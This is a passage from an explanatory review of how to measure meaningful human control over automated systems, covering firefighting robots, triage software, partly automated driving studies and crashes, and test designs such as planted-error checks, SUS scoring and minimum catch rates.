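Both robots explained why they were keeping a decision or passing it on. The explanation had three versions, each used in a third of the conditions. The basic version gave the situation, the options and the predicted sensitivity. The second added a chart of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. The third described the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

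Participants who saw the consequences took over more decisions. With the more autonomous robot, they did so increasingly often as a decision's sensitivity rose above 4.1, while the other two groups did not. One participant said that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions". However, the overall association between explanation type and what people did was weak, at 0.09 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

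The explanations made no measurable difference to either kind of trust, to how far people said they agreed with the robots, or to the control score. Only the lowest part of the control score counts, so a loss in one part can hide a gain in another, which is why the five experts had wanted to see every part. This helps to explain why people could intervene more without scoring higher. Among those who saw the consequences, poor intervention was the weakest part in only 4 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for the chart and 16 per cent for the basic message. But difficulty managing the task was the weakest part in 24 per cent of cases, compared with about 17 and 16 per cent respectively, probably because taking over more decisions gave people more to cope with.

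The health professionals in the 2021 triage study barely used the software's explanations, which covered its level of confidence, which facts about a patient had mattered and why it had not chosen another option. They blamed time pressure. "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients," said one. Afterwards they called the explanations useful. Some asked for one only when they disagreed with the software, so a person who trusts it too much may never open the explanation that could correct the mistake.

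The timing of an explanation may therefore matter as much as its content. The firefighting robots displayed their explanations at the moment of decision, as a short list of consequences that bore directly on what to do next. But the researchers wrote those consequences by hand, knowing exactly what could happen in their simulated building. A real robot would have to predict them, and a wrong prediction could lead its operator to take over the wrong decisions.

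### Steering a robot through smoke

*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a doctoral thesis (Verhagen, 2026), describes a robot system based on advice from firefighters. They told Verhagen that their biggest difficulty was steering a robot by camera when they could hardly see. They wanted help with navigation but were content to recognise victims and doors themselves. In the system, the operator marks victims, doors and obstacles on a map. The robot proposes three destinations, using 22 rules drawn from firefighters' knowledge, and drives to the one the operator picks.

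Verhagen compared this system with a joystick, using a small robot in a model building. Moving boxes served as walls, waste bins with sad faces served as victims, and a blurred camera image imitated smoke. Four people tried both methods. The median number of crashes was 0.5 with the new system and 3 with the joystick. However, participants reached only 37.5 per cent of the rooms with the new system, compared with 87.5 per cent with the joystick, and found a third of the victims instead of three-quarters. They still appreciated the new system, mostly because they found the joystick frustrating.

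Another 26 people watched screen recordings of both methods and came to the opposite view. They rated the new system as more work (50 compared with 39 out of 100) and less usable (47 compared with 65), and they preferred the joystick. A firefighting expert who had operated such robots watched the same recordings and favoured the new system, but wanted the option of full manual control.

Four users are too few to show which method is better. But the disagreement suggests that Verhagen is right to distrust video as a test of teamwork, since viewers never felt how hard the joystick was to use. The users made every final decision, but two of them pointed out that they could choose only from the robot's three suggestions.

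### When nobody can say which decision was right

None of these participants had to explain a death to a family or an inquiry. Simulations can test whether people notice a problem and whether the machine responds when they intervene. They are much less informative about responsibility, because participants can tell a researcher they feel responsible without facing any consequences.

Most of the participants were also new to the work. Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that people with triage experience might control the software better. Tests with amateurs can still reveal that an interface hides important information, but a hospital cannot use their scores to predict how many errors its nurses would catch. The professionals said prior instruction gave them no control, while the amateurs' ratings hardly changed. Medical experience could explain this difference, but so could the method,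 since one study used interviews and the other used rating scales.

Rounds of 16 patients or 15 minutes were long enough to find out whether people can follow what a machine is doing, but too short to show whether their attention would fade or whether practice would make divided cases less tiring.

The hardest problem is deciding what counts as a correct moral decision. Driving researchers can record whether someone braked in time. The triage and firefighting studies judged decisions against one nurse's opinion, participants' own stated values and the average comfort of 54 people. Comfort is an especially doubtful standard because it measures acceptance rather than moral correctness.

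Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest having several experts judge each decision, taking the remaining beds into account. They also suggest asking participants to make the decision again afterwards and explain their reasons. Testing with paired cases, as in the triage requirement sheet, requires less agreement about the right answer. Two doctors who disagree about which patient should get the last bed may still agree that the patient's marital status should not affect the answer, and a tester can check whether it does.

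## Evaluating control in partly automated driving

Researchers who study automated driving avoid much of the disagreement about right answers that complicated the triage experiments, because an error such as steering towards a motorcyclist is obvious. They still have to find out whether anyone had meaningful control of the car. They have tried analysing designs and crashes on paper, interviewing drivers, and testing drivers in a simulator.

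### What the driver still has to do

SAE International, a standards organisation, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed. At Level 2 it does both, but the driver must always watch the road and correct the car when necessary. At Level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when alerted. Levels 4 and 5 do not rely on a driver as backup. Most systems on sale are at Level 2, according to *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026).

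These levels describe how the driver and the car divide the work, but not whether the driver can do their part. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) cites research in which drivers needed from 2 to 26 seconds to take over from an automated car. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 56 metres in 2 seconds and more than 700 metres in 26. A driver may therefore have *operational control*, meaning that the pedals and steering wheel work, but still be unable to take over in time to prevent a crash.

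*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports on a workshop where 11 experts from industry, government and research agreed that drivers' control at Levels 2 and 3 is often not meaningful. The experts described drivers who overestimate what the car can do, and some who do not know which mode it is in. They considered it unrealistic and potentially dangerous to expect a Level 3 driver to step in when needed.

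### Scoring a design on paper

The Delft researchers' *evaluation cascade table* turns the tracing condition into a score. As Santoni de Sio and colleagues explain, assessors rate everyone involved with the car on a six-point scale, with a top score of 5, for four aspects:

- operational control: how far someone or something is steering, braking and accelerating;
- human involvement: how far a person has a part in this;
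- understanding: how well that person understands the system and can use it;
- moral awareness: how well that person understands their moral responsibility for what the system does.

For each aspect, the assessors take the highest rating that anyone received, on the grounds that one capable person may be enough. They then work down the list and carry forward the lower of two numbers:

**new score = the lower of (score so far, highest rating for this aspect)**

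The score after the last aspect is the final score. As in the firefighting experiment, a high rating for one aspect cannot make up for a low rating for another.

In one case, the researchers scored a dual-mode car, which a person can drive manually or allow to drive itself. It got 5 for operational control and 4 for human involvement, because it was fairly easy to establish who or what was operating it. It got only 2 for both understanding and moral awareness, so its final score was 2 out of 5. An assessor who had stopped after the first two aspects would have given the car nearly full marks. Tracing fails at the third step because nobody involved understands well enough what the system does in practice. Better driver training alone would not raise the final score, because moral awareness would still be rated 2.

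One flaw in the table is that the highest rating for each aspect can come from a different person. Suppose an engineer scores 5 for understanding and 1 for moral awareness, while the driver scores 1 and 5. With the same 5 and 4 for the first two aspects, the car would get a final score of 4, although the tracing condition requires both qualities in the same person and neither person comes close to meeting it. Assessors could avoid this by taking the lower of each person's scores for the last two aspects and using the highest of these, which here would be 1. The ratings are also the assessors' own judgements, so two teams could reasonably score the same car differently.

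### Crashes in which no one had both knowledge and responsibility

In *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) found much the same division between drivers and manufacturers in three real crashes. In Florida in 2016, a Tesla driver died when the car hit the side of a lorry's trailer. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and another Tesla hit a parked police car in California.

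The Uber car's software detected the pedestrian six seconds before the collision. At 1.3 seconds before impact, it determined that the car needed to brake, but Uber had disabled emergency braking and had not designed the car to alert its operator. The operator was distracted and reacted less than a second before the collision.

Calvert and colleagues conclude that all three cars failed the tracking condition because they did not brake properly for obstacles that people would have wanted them to avoid. They assess tracing separately for drivers and designers. Drivers could be expected to know that others might hold them responsible for a crash, but they probably could not judge how well the car would react, or how slowly they themselves would react after monitoring it for a long time. The manufacturers evidently knew their systems' limits, since they told drivers to stay alert at all times.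 Yet many companies used such warnings to avoid blame, which the researchers take as a sign that designers did not fully see themselves as responsible.

This last inference is the weakest part of the analysis. A disclaimer that lawyers wrote to limit a company's liability reveals little about what its engineers think they owe to other road users. The verdict on tracking is also quick, because crashes are by definition cases where something failed, and even a system that responds very reliably to human reasons will sometimes fail. Calvert and colleagues acknowledge that a human driver might have crashed in the same situations.

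Analysis can also reveal a problem without an experiment, before anyone is hurt. In a truck platoon, several lorries follow a leader at very short distances to save fuel, and software keeps them in line. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2018), in *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning*, considered a gap of 0.3 seconds, which is less than 7 metres at 80 kilometres an hour. The drivers behind the leader must supervise their own lorries and intervene if necessary. They cannot do this, because the lorry in front blocks almost their entire view and 0.3 seconds is too short for a person to react. Calvert and colleagues suggest that the lead driver should be responsible for avoiding sudden hazards.

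Researchers have also tried to calculate control. In *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, Calvert and Mecacci (2020) express parts of the tracking and tracing conditions as equations and apply them to a simulated car that has to overtake a cyclist safely and still arrive on time. They could do this only for a narrowly defined case, because nobody knows how to write an equation for something like society's values. The equations help engineers include human reasons in a design, but they leave out too much to measure control yet.

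### What Tesla drivers reported

Analysts who evaluate control without studying drivers directly have to guess what drivers know and how they feel. In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) used interviews with people who drove partly automated Teslas, including users of "Full Self-Driving Beta", which required driver supervision despite its name.

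One analysis compared how well the cars followed drivers' reasons with how safe the drivers felt and how much they trusted the system. Another used drivers' accounts to assess both tracking and tracing. Suryana found that the degree to which the cars met each condition changed during driving, as did drivers' sense of safety, trust, responsibility and readiness to intervene. George and colleagues conclude that interviews of this kind show partial agreement with the requirements of meaningful human control.

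Suryana's more troubling conclusion is that people will keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if they constantly see the situation as potentially hazardous. If this is true, each improvement in the car's driving will make its supervisor feel less responsible. "Only" seems too strong, since people can know they are responsible without feeling in danger. But Suryana does identify a conflict between improving the automation and maintaining the supervisor's sense of responsibility, and designers cannot resolve it by making the car seem dangerous.

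Drivers are not entirely to blame for their poor understanding of these systems. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who thought that nobody was responsible, or felt responsible, for making sure buyers understood their cars' driver-assistance features. Some examiners doubted that drivers could learn to monitor a car properly. They wanted intuitive features that do not make monitoring one of the driver's main tasks.

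Interviews are a good way to locate failures because drivers can explain what they wanted, what the car did and whether they were ready to step in. For example, if a driver wanted to wait behind a cyclist but the car pulled out to overtake, that would be a failure of tracking. If a driver thought the car was steering when it was not, that would point to a problem with tracing.

Drivers' accounts do not provide an overall score. People remember alarming moments better than uneventful journeys, so interviews cannot establish how often the car fails. Drivers who use the same car on different roads may describe it very differently. There is also no agreed way to weigh sensible lane changes against a missed cyclist. The interviews that Suryana used came from earlier research, and George and colleagues point out that the questions were not designed to measure meaningful human control. Drivers also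 cannot report failures they never noticed, or know whether an engineer at the manufacturer accepted responsibility for the software. Suryana predicts that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control".

### A car that fails without warning

George and colleagues put 24 students and researchers, aged 23 to 36, in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology to observe and question them at the same time. The participants wore virtual-reality headsets and held a steering wheel that could push back against their hands.

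Each run lasted about 103 seconds, on 1.4 kilometres of two-way country road. The car kept to 50 kilometres an hour, and the participants could steer but not brake or accelerate. They had to overtake nine slower vehicles by moving into the opposite lane, where five other vehicles came towards them. Each participant did one run with manual steering, then eight with automated steering.

The automation followed a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand. In every automated run, this path led the car towards a motorcyclist, as if its sensors had missed the rider. The researchers varied where this happened. The car gave no warning, so the participant had to notice the problem and steer away to avoid a crash. The researchers had told participants that the system was still in development and might cause collisions, and that they needed to intervene if it behaved unsafely.

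Four of the automated runs used *haptic shared control*, in which the driver and the automation turn the wheel at the same time. The driver feels the automation's steering through the wheel and can push with or against it. The other four used *traded control*, in which only one steers at a time. When a driver turned the wheel with more than a slight force, the automation gave the driver full control. Once the driver had eased off for more than a second, the automation gradually took over again. The order of the runs was random.

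After each automated run, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five were based on properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had derived from the theory. These covered whether participants had enough control, felt the car understood their intentions, understood its behaviour, felt they and the car were working towards the same goal, and felt responsible. The other two concerned safety and trust. At the end, participants described in their own words what had strengthened or weakened each feeling.

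### Faster reactions under shared control

George and colleagues made eight predictions about how driving would differ between the two modes, and four were correct. The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much the results varied overall.

| Measure | Result under shared control, compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Reaction time after the car began to steer towards the motorcyclist | Shorter, by 1.33 |
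| Shortest time to collision, meaning the time left before the car would hit the motorcyclist | Longer, by 0.35 |
| Strongest force the driver used on the wheel | Lower, by 0.57 |
| Number of times the driver intervened | Higher, by 1.37 |
| Steering conflict, steering reversals, smoothness of the car's path and distance from the recorded path | No measurable difference |

The likely explanation is that drivers who are already helping to steer can respond sooner than drivers who have been sitting back, and have less need to turn the wheel sharply. This fits the concern that people who only monitor a machine stop paying attention, and suggests that designers should give the driver something to do.

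Some of the difference may come from how the researchers measured it. Under shared control, they counted a reaction from the moment the driver and the automation began to pull against each other. Under traded control, they counted it from the moment authority passed to the driver. They used the same two definitions to count interventions. A driver who constantly works against the wheel will produce many such moments under shared control, perhaps including some unrelated to the motorcyclist. The difference in time to collision is smaller but more convincing, because time to collision is defined the same way for both modes.

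Participants also seemed to prefer shared control, rating it higher for control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. George and colleagues had not predicted these differences and treat them as tentative. Neither version was the best of its kind. In particular, the traded version had no sound to warn drivers or prompt them to take over, and a good alarm might have narrowed the gap between the two.

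### Ratings that did not match the driving

George and colleagues also made 15 predictions about how participants' ratings would relate to what they did in the same run. For instance, they expected people who reacted faster to feel more in control, and people who intervened more often to feel more responsible.

Only one of the 15 predictions was confirmed. The more steering conflict participants experienced, the less they felt that the car understood them. The researchers measured conflict from the forces that driver and automation applied in opposite directions. Several participants complained that the wheel resisted them or pushed them where they did not want to go, which supports this result.

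Contrary to the researchers' expectations, participants who reacted more slowly to the failure felt *more* in control. George and colleagues considered whether feeling in control had made people complacent, but doubted it because shared control produced both faster reactions and a stronger feeling of control. However, their analysis had already adjusted for the difference between the modes, so complacency could still explain the pattern within each mode. They also suggested that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may make people feel that they have done more. Participants gave their ratings after the run, so making a large correction could have increased their feeling of control, rather than that feeling slowing their reaction.

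If 15 independent tests each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, at least one false alarm is more likely than not. A common strict correction requires a p-value below 0.0033 for each test. The steering conflict result meets this threshold, at 0.001, but the reaction time result does not, at 0.014. The steering conflict result is therefore fairly reliable for a study of this size, while the reaction time result needs repeating before anyone bases a theory on it.

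The study found no clear support for the other 13 predictions, but this does not prove that those links are absent, because a study with 24 participants could easily have missed a weak one. George and colleagues also suspect that averages over a whole run hide the moments that matter, such as a hard tug on the wheel that a driver may remember better than the 90 smooth seconds around it.

### Why feeling in control is not enough

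The car had no information about participants' intentions and followed the same kind of recorded path whatever they wanted. Some participants still said it had correctly anticipated what they wanted to do, such as when to overtake, because they felt understood when the path happened to suit them. The automation failed the counterfactual test for tracking because different intentions would not have changed its target path, and drivers could make the car respond only with their own hands.

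George and colleagues infer that designers may be able to create a feeling of mutual understanding through careful tuning, without building a car that adapts to its driver. This would make driving more pleasant, and gentler steering may also make the car easier to correct. But a manufacturer could use the same method to raise its ratings while the car remained just as likely to fail to detect a motorcyclist. The feeling of being understood is therefore not evidence that a car tracks its driver's reasons.

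Drivers' ratings of how much control they have are not a safe substitute for measuring it either. If higher ratings really are linked to slower reactions, a developer who chose the design with the highest ratings could be selecting for the moments when drivers came closest to crashing. To find out whether drivers can control the car, the developer needs to measure how often they notice a failure and how much time they have left when they act. Ratings are still useful for identifying drivers who may stop trying to intervene because they feel powerless, or stop watching because they feel too secure.

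Participants' sense of responsibility was also a poor guide to what they deserved blame for. They rated it fairly high in both modes, although the researchers had programmed all the failures. Telling people beforehand that they had to intervene seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible. A manufacturer could do the same with a warning in the manual, leaving its customers in what Elish calls the moral crumple zone.

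Participants' comments show that drivers can feel less responsible for opposite reasons. One felt less responsible under traded control when not physically steering, and another felt less responsible under shared control after the wheel had forced certain moves. One participant felt more responsible because the system was unfamiliar and hard to trust, which is close to what Suryana concluded from the interviews. But another reported knowing that they were responsible even when not steering, so a sense of danger may not be essential to feeling responsible.

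Suryana concludes that recordings of the car's behaviour can capture parts of tracking in particular events, but that nobody can infer tracing from behaviour alone. A recording may show that a driver grabbed the wheel after 1.2 seconds, but not whether the driver understood the car's limits, or whether anyone at the manufacturer knew that the software missed motorcyclists and accepted responsibility for selling it. To find out, an investigator would need to question the driver and the manufacturer's staff and read the company's records.

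### What a short simulator test can miss

All the participants came from the student and research community around one university, and none was older than 36, so George and colleagues present their results as a trial of the method, not as findings about drivers in general. To keep the questionnaire short, they measured each feeling with a single statement. "I felt responsible" could mean that someone was careful, had a duty to supervise or expected to take the blame. The control rating did not measure how much participants knew about the traffic or how hard they had to work.

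The participants' comments need similar caution. Two researchers separately judged which of 57 possible influences the participants had mentioned, and agreed on 38, or two-thirds. One standard measure of their agreement was −0.20, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Another measure, which works better when almost every answer is "yes", was 0.54. The researchers then discussed their disagreements and settled on 47 influences. The final list is a reasonable source of ideas for designers, but the number of items on it means little.

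The frequency of the failures matters more for judging control. Every automated run contained one, so after two or three runs an attentive participant would have expected another within a couple of minutes. A commuter may drive for months before a car makes a comparable mistake. The experiment therefore measured how quickly alert people react, and its reaction times are probably shorter than a manufacturer should expect on real roads. Participants also knew that a crash could not hurt them, and they could not brake, though many drivers would have done that first.

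Finally, the human was always right in these failures. George and colleagues want future experiments to include situations in which the car performs better, for example because it has detected a vehicle in the driver's blind spot. Letting drivers overrule the car effortlessly helps when the software has missed a motorcyclist, but in the blind-spot case it would make it easier for the driver to cause a crash.

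## Testing the four requirements together during development

A short simulator test can measure how quickly people react to a failure, but not whether they will still be checking the machine a year later. Developers therefore need several kinds of test over the life of a product, and should consider all four requirements throughout. A team that tested only usability at first, and control only at the end, could discover too late that nobody can supervise its most popular design.

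Riekki and Mämmelä suggest that a team start by writing scenarios, then derive performance criteria from them, model the system, and identify the problems that need research. For the triage aid, a scenario might be a nurse who receives a wrong proposal during a busy hour. The criterion would be how many such errors nurses correct in time, and the model would cover the nurse, the software and the queue. If no known design meets the criterion, the team has found a research problem.

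Riekki and Mämmelä also distinguish verification, which compares a prototype with its written requirements, from validation, which checks whether it meets people's needs in a real environment. An aid could pass verification but fail validation if the team forgot to write down an important requirement.

### Who measures what at each stage

The table extends this sequence to the triage aid's later development and use.

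| Stage | What the team measures | Who measures it | Decision that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and workshops | Which tasks need help, whose reasons count, which errors would do most harm | Social scientists, with nurses, patients and engineers | Whether to build the aid, and which minimum levels to set |
| Prototype tests | Task success, completion times, usability scores, how well nurses predict the aid's proposals | Usability specialists and engineers | Which design to develop further |
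| Simulation with planted errors | Errors caught in time, false alarms, time needed and time available | Human-factors researchers, with senior doctors who settle the right answers | Whether to try the aid with real patients |
| Field trial | Waiting times, workload, acceptance, corrections, outcomes traced to a person | Hospital staff, social scientists and an independent auditor | Whether to release, change or abandon the aid |
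| Monitoring after release | Errors in a random sample of cases, complaints, workarounds | The hospital's safety team and the supplier's engineers | Whether to continue, restrict, retest or withdraw it |

In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) write that developers often leave tests with human operators until late, when changes are difficult, and that many projects assume a person will fix the machine's errors but do not test this effectively. They also point out that a system with 95 per cent reliable AI may perform worse than one with 90 per cent reliable AI if people struggle to correct it. If people fixed a fifth of the first system's errors and four-fifths of the second's, and never spoiled a correct result, the first system would end up 96 per cent reliable and the second 98 per cent.

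This makes it risky for engineers to test the software while social scientists separately test the users. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of measures: largely objective measures of the machine, measures of people that rely heavily on their own judgements, and measures of the team. Control has to be measured at the team level, so the two professions have to design those tests together. Engineers can alter the software's output and record every action to the second, while social scientists can make the task realistic enough for nurses to behave normally and find out afterwards why they missed something. Metcalfe and van Diggelen expect the roles of designer, evaluator and user to blur as people and AI adapt to each other. That may help a development team improve its product, but it is also a reason to let someone outside the team decide whether the product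 passes.

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) recommends three tiers: tests of the AI alone, quicker tests with stand-ins for human users, and tests with real participants for systems close to deployment. Some stand-ins are AI models trained on records of human behaviour. The paper warns that these models probably underrepresent fatigue and bias, which are among the main things a control test has to detect. A team could use them to find a confusing screen, but not to estimate how many errors tired nurses will miss.

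Planted errors belong in a realistic copy of the hospital's system that has no connection to live records, so that none can reach a patient. During the field trial, the team has to record the errors that occur naturally. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports such a record from three experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents, showing who introduced, noticed and fixed each error. The person detected 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the errors that one group of agents introduced. Agents found many of the errors themselves while the person checked whether the results made physical sense, so these low figures do not prove weak supervision. But such a log leaves out errors that nobody noticed, so a field trial cannot replace tests with planted errors.

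Surveys after release have the same gap. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British family doctors who use AI to write up consultations. Of these, 44 per cent said they found errors in 10 to 30 per cent of the documents, but the doctors could not report errors they had missed. A hospital should therefore have a senior doctor reassess a random sample of patients, including those for whom the nurse accepted the aid's proposal.

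### Measuring usefulness, usability and acceptance

The basic measure of usefulness is task success. In triage, this could be the share of patients whom nurses with the aid place at the level that senior doctors agreed on beforehand. The team needs the same figure for nurses working without the aid, since they may already do well.

For usability, a questionnaire can supplement observation. The most common is the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke devised at the Digital Equipment Corporation in the 1980s. Lewis (2018), in *The System Usability Scale*, describes how Brooke wrote 50 statements, had 20 colleagues try one easy and one difficult program, and kept the ten statements that best separated the two. Users rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Odd-numbered statements are favourable and even-numbered ones unfavourable, so the scoring reverses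 the even ones:

- for each odd-numbered statement, points = rating − 1;
- for each even-numbered statement, points = 5 − rating;
- **SUS score = 2.5 × total points**.

A statement left blank counts as a 3. The ratings below come from an invented nurse, and the statements are shortened.

| Statement | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use it often | 4 | 3 |
| 2. It is needlessly complex | 2 | 3 |
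| 3. It is easy to use | 4 | 3 |
| 4. I would need technical help | 2 | 3 |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 4 | 3 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 3 | 2 |
| 8. It is awkward to use | 2 | 3 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 4 | 3 |
| 10. I had to learn a lot first | 1 | 4 |

The points add up to 30, so the score is 2.5 × 30 = 75. Scores run from 0 to 100 but are not percentages, as *Freehand Sketching for End-User Programming of Robot Swarms* (2026) points out. They become meaningful when compared with the scores of other products. The average is about 68, and on a grading scale based on 446 studies, a mean score of 75 earns a B, which puts a product in roughly the top 30 per cent. Users in one survey gave Excel 56.5 and Google's search engine 92.7.

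Brooke called the scale "quick and dirty", and HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025) reports that the original article followed only three of 13 recommended steps for developing a questionnaire. It reported no test of reliability or validity. Later researchers supplied much of this evidence. One analysis of more than 2,300 completed questionnaires found a reliability of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. In another study, samples of 12 users were enough to identify the better of two websites. A dozen nurses may therefore be enough to choose between two screens, though far too few to estimate how often nurses miss a rare error.

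Some researchers also treat SUS scores as a sign of acceptance, partly because the first statement is about future use. Measuring acceptance with a separate question is safer, since a nurse may find the aid easy to use and still not want it. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), participants completed the SUS and rated the statement "I would feel comfortable using these results in my research". A hospital could ask nurses whether they would be comfortable acting on the aid's proposals, and ask patients whether they are willing to let the hospital use it.

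Answers to questions about trust need careful interpretation. A short questionnaire in *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) includes the statement "I can count on it to be correct all the time". Strong agreement from a triage nurse is a warning sign that the nurse may rely on the system too much, even though it might look like a good result.

### Measuring control

To run a planted-error test, a team takes past cases on which senior doctors agree, puts errors into some of the aid's proposals, and mixes these with correct ones. Nurses work through the cases at a realistic pace. The team treats an error as caught only if a nurse corrects it before it would have affected the patient's care. The team also counts the correct proposals that nurses changed for the worse, because a nurse who rejected every proposal would catch every error.

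PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a test of this kind by Biro and colleagues (2025). Twenty family doctors each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor addressed the errors in all four. Yet 90 per cent agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75 per cent that they were safe to use. The doctors' opinions alone would therefore have given a clinic good reason to adopt the software.

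*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, in which confidence was an equally poor guide to whether they had caught the defects. Participants felt confident even though they missed defects that produced no visible failure. They missed them because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

The result also depends on which errors the team plants. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI tools review them. The best tool found 71 and all the tools together found 93. The seven that every tool missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. People have similar trouble with omissions in AI-written medical notes, according to *For the record*, because they have to notice that something is absent. Larger errors are easier to see.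 In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 29 per cent of planted two-point errors and 55 per cent of four-point errors.

A team could therefore raise its score by planting only large, obvious errors. To prevent this, it should include mistakes that earlier versions of the aid made and report each type separately. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* describes a planned trial of AI-written hospital discharge documents with seven categories of error fixed in advance, including wrong facts, omissions, unsupported statements and contradictions. If the hospital used one such list both to plant errors and to monitor real ones, it could later check whether the planted errors resembled the real ones.

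Another measure of control compares the time nurses have with the time they need:

**time margin = time available − time needed**

Suppose a proposal takes effect after 90 seconds and a nurse typically takes 50 seconds to check it, leaving a margin of 40 seconds. If one check in ten takes more than 110 seconds, the nurse's correction for those patients will come more than 20 seconds too late, so the team should report the slow checks as well as the typical one. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note, so a clinic that allowed one minute could not expect the same quality of review.

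The last measure is the share of outcomes that an auditor can trace to a person who can explain them. The auditor picks outcomes at random, follows the records to a named person, and asks what the aid did and what that person could have changed. Suppose the records for 50 patients lead to a named person in 46 cases, and 38 of those people can explain the outcome adequately. The result is 38 out of 50, or 76 per cent. Leaving out the four untraceable cases would hide the worst failures and raise the result to 83 per cent.

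Some people can explain one decision after the fact without understanding the software. The auditor can test their understanding with a short quiz like the one in *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), which asked participants what an AI agent would do in three situations.

A named person may also lack the power to change anything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends auditing accountability in two passes. Testers first use each person's real account to find out whether that person can reject, stop or reverse an action. They then ask users, reviewers and managers what they believe the system does and who can stop it, and compare the answers with the records. Engineers are better equipped for the permission tests and social scientists for the interviews.

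### Two versions of the triage aid

In this invented comparison, a hospital has two versions of the aid that run the same software. In version A, the nurse must choose a level of urgency before seeing the aid's proposal. Version B shows the proposal at once, next to a large "accept" button. The hospital randomly assigns ten nurses to each version, and each nurse encounters four serious planted errors.

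| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness: patients placed at the right level when the aid's proposal was right | 78% | 90% |
| Usability: average SUS score | 70 | 85 |
| Acceptance: nurses and patients willing for the hospital to use it | 70% | 88% |
| Control: planted errors caught in time | 34 of 40 (85%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |

Version B performs best on the first three measures, partly because its users seldom replace a correct proposal with a wrong one of their own. For the same reason, they accept more than half of the planted errors.

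Forty errors are a small sample, so the true rates could differ from these. The 95 per cent interval, a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, is about 71 to 93 per cent for A and about 31 to 60 per cent for B. The hospital decided beforehand that nurses must catch at least 70 per cent of errors before it would start a field trial in which a second nurse rechecks every patient. A passes and B fails, but neither is ready for release, which requires nurses to catch nine in ten errors under the earlier requirement sheet.

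A's pass is less secure than it looks, because the calculation treats the 40 results as independent. A careful nurse will tend to catch all four of her errors, and a hurried one may miss several. If results from the same nurse had a correlation of 0.2, the 40 errors would carry as much information as 25 independent ones. A's interval would then start at about 66 per cent, while B's whole interval would still lie below 70 per cent. The hospital should test more nurses before relying on A.

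Now suppose the hospital had averaged the four figures with equal weights:

- **A = (78 + 70 + 70 + 85) ÷ 4 = 75.75**
- **B = (90 + 85 + 88 + 45) ÷ 4 = 77**

B would win, but the totals would not show that its users missed more than half of the serious errors. With the other three measures weighted equally, A would win only if control counted for more than about 27 per cent of the total. A version with no control at all but full marks on the other three measures would score 75, almost the same as A. Adding SUS scores to percentages is also doubtful arithmetic.

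### When to set a minimum

There is still a serious argument for choosing B, because people who review a mostly accurate system can introduce more errors than they remove. With the figures above, B would place more patients at the right level overall unless the aid erred in more than about 23 per cent of cases.

The argument is sound only if all mistakes matter equally and the aid's error rate stays the same. Most of A's extra mistakes might move a patient up or down by one level, while the planted errors included heart attacks that the aid had labelled as minor. And if an update made the aid miss a whole class of heart attacks, B's users would find it hard to notice.

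A minimum is most defensible when a failure could be severe or irreversible, when the people harmed are not those who benefit from the convenience, or when dangerous cases are too rare to affect an average. A trade-off is often better for something like an email sorter, whose mistakes affect its own users and are easy for them to undo. Even in a hospital, a minimum can be too high. If nurses without an aid miss many of the same heart attacks, rejecting an imperfect aid could lead to more deaths, so the hospital needs to know how nurses perform without one before it sets the minimum.

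Riekki and Mämmelä explain that when goals conflict, optimisation can leave several solutions, none better than another in every respect, so the choice between them depends on human preference. The developers can say what is technically achievable, but they should not set the minimum alone, because they benefit if the product passes. Nurses, patients and senior doctors should help to set it, and the hospital's board, which answers for the result, should approve it. Jarmak advises against borrowing a pass rate from another system and recommends deciding in advance which failures would invalidate a claim of accountability. Deciding in advance matters because a team that already knows B is popular will be tempted to decide that 45 per cent is enough.

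Van de Poel's warning about powerful stakeholders applies here too. One contributor to Helmer and colleagues' report warns that the testing standards armed forces adopt will depend on which interest group wins. Publishing the minimum with the reasons for it would at least let outsiders object.

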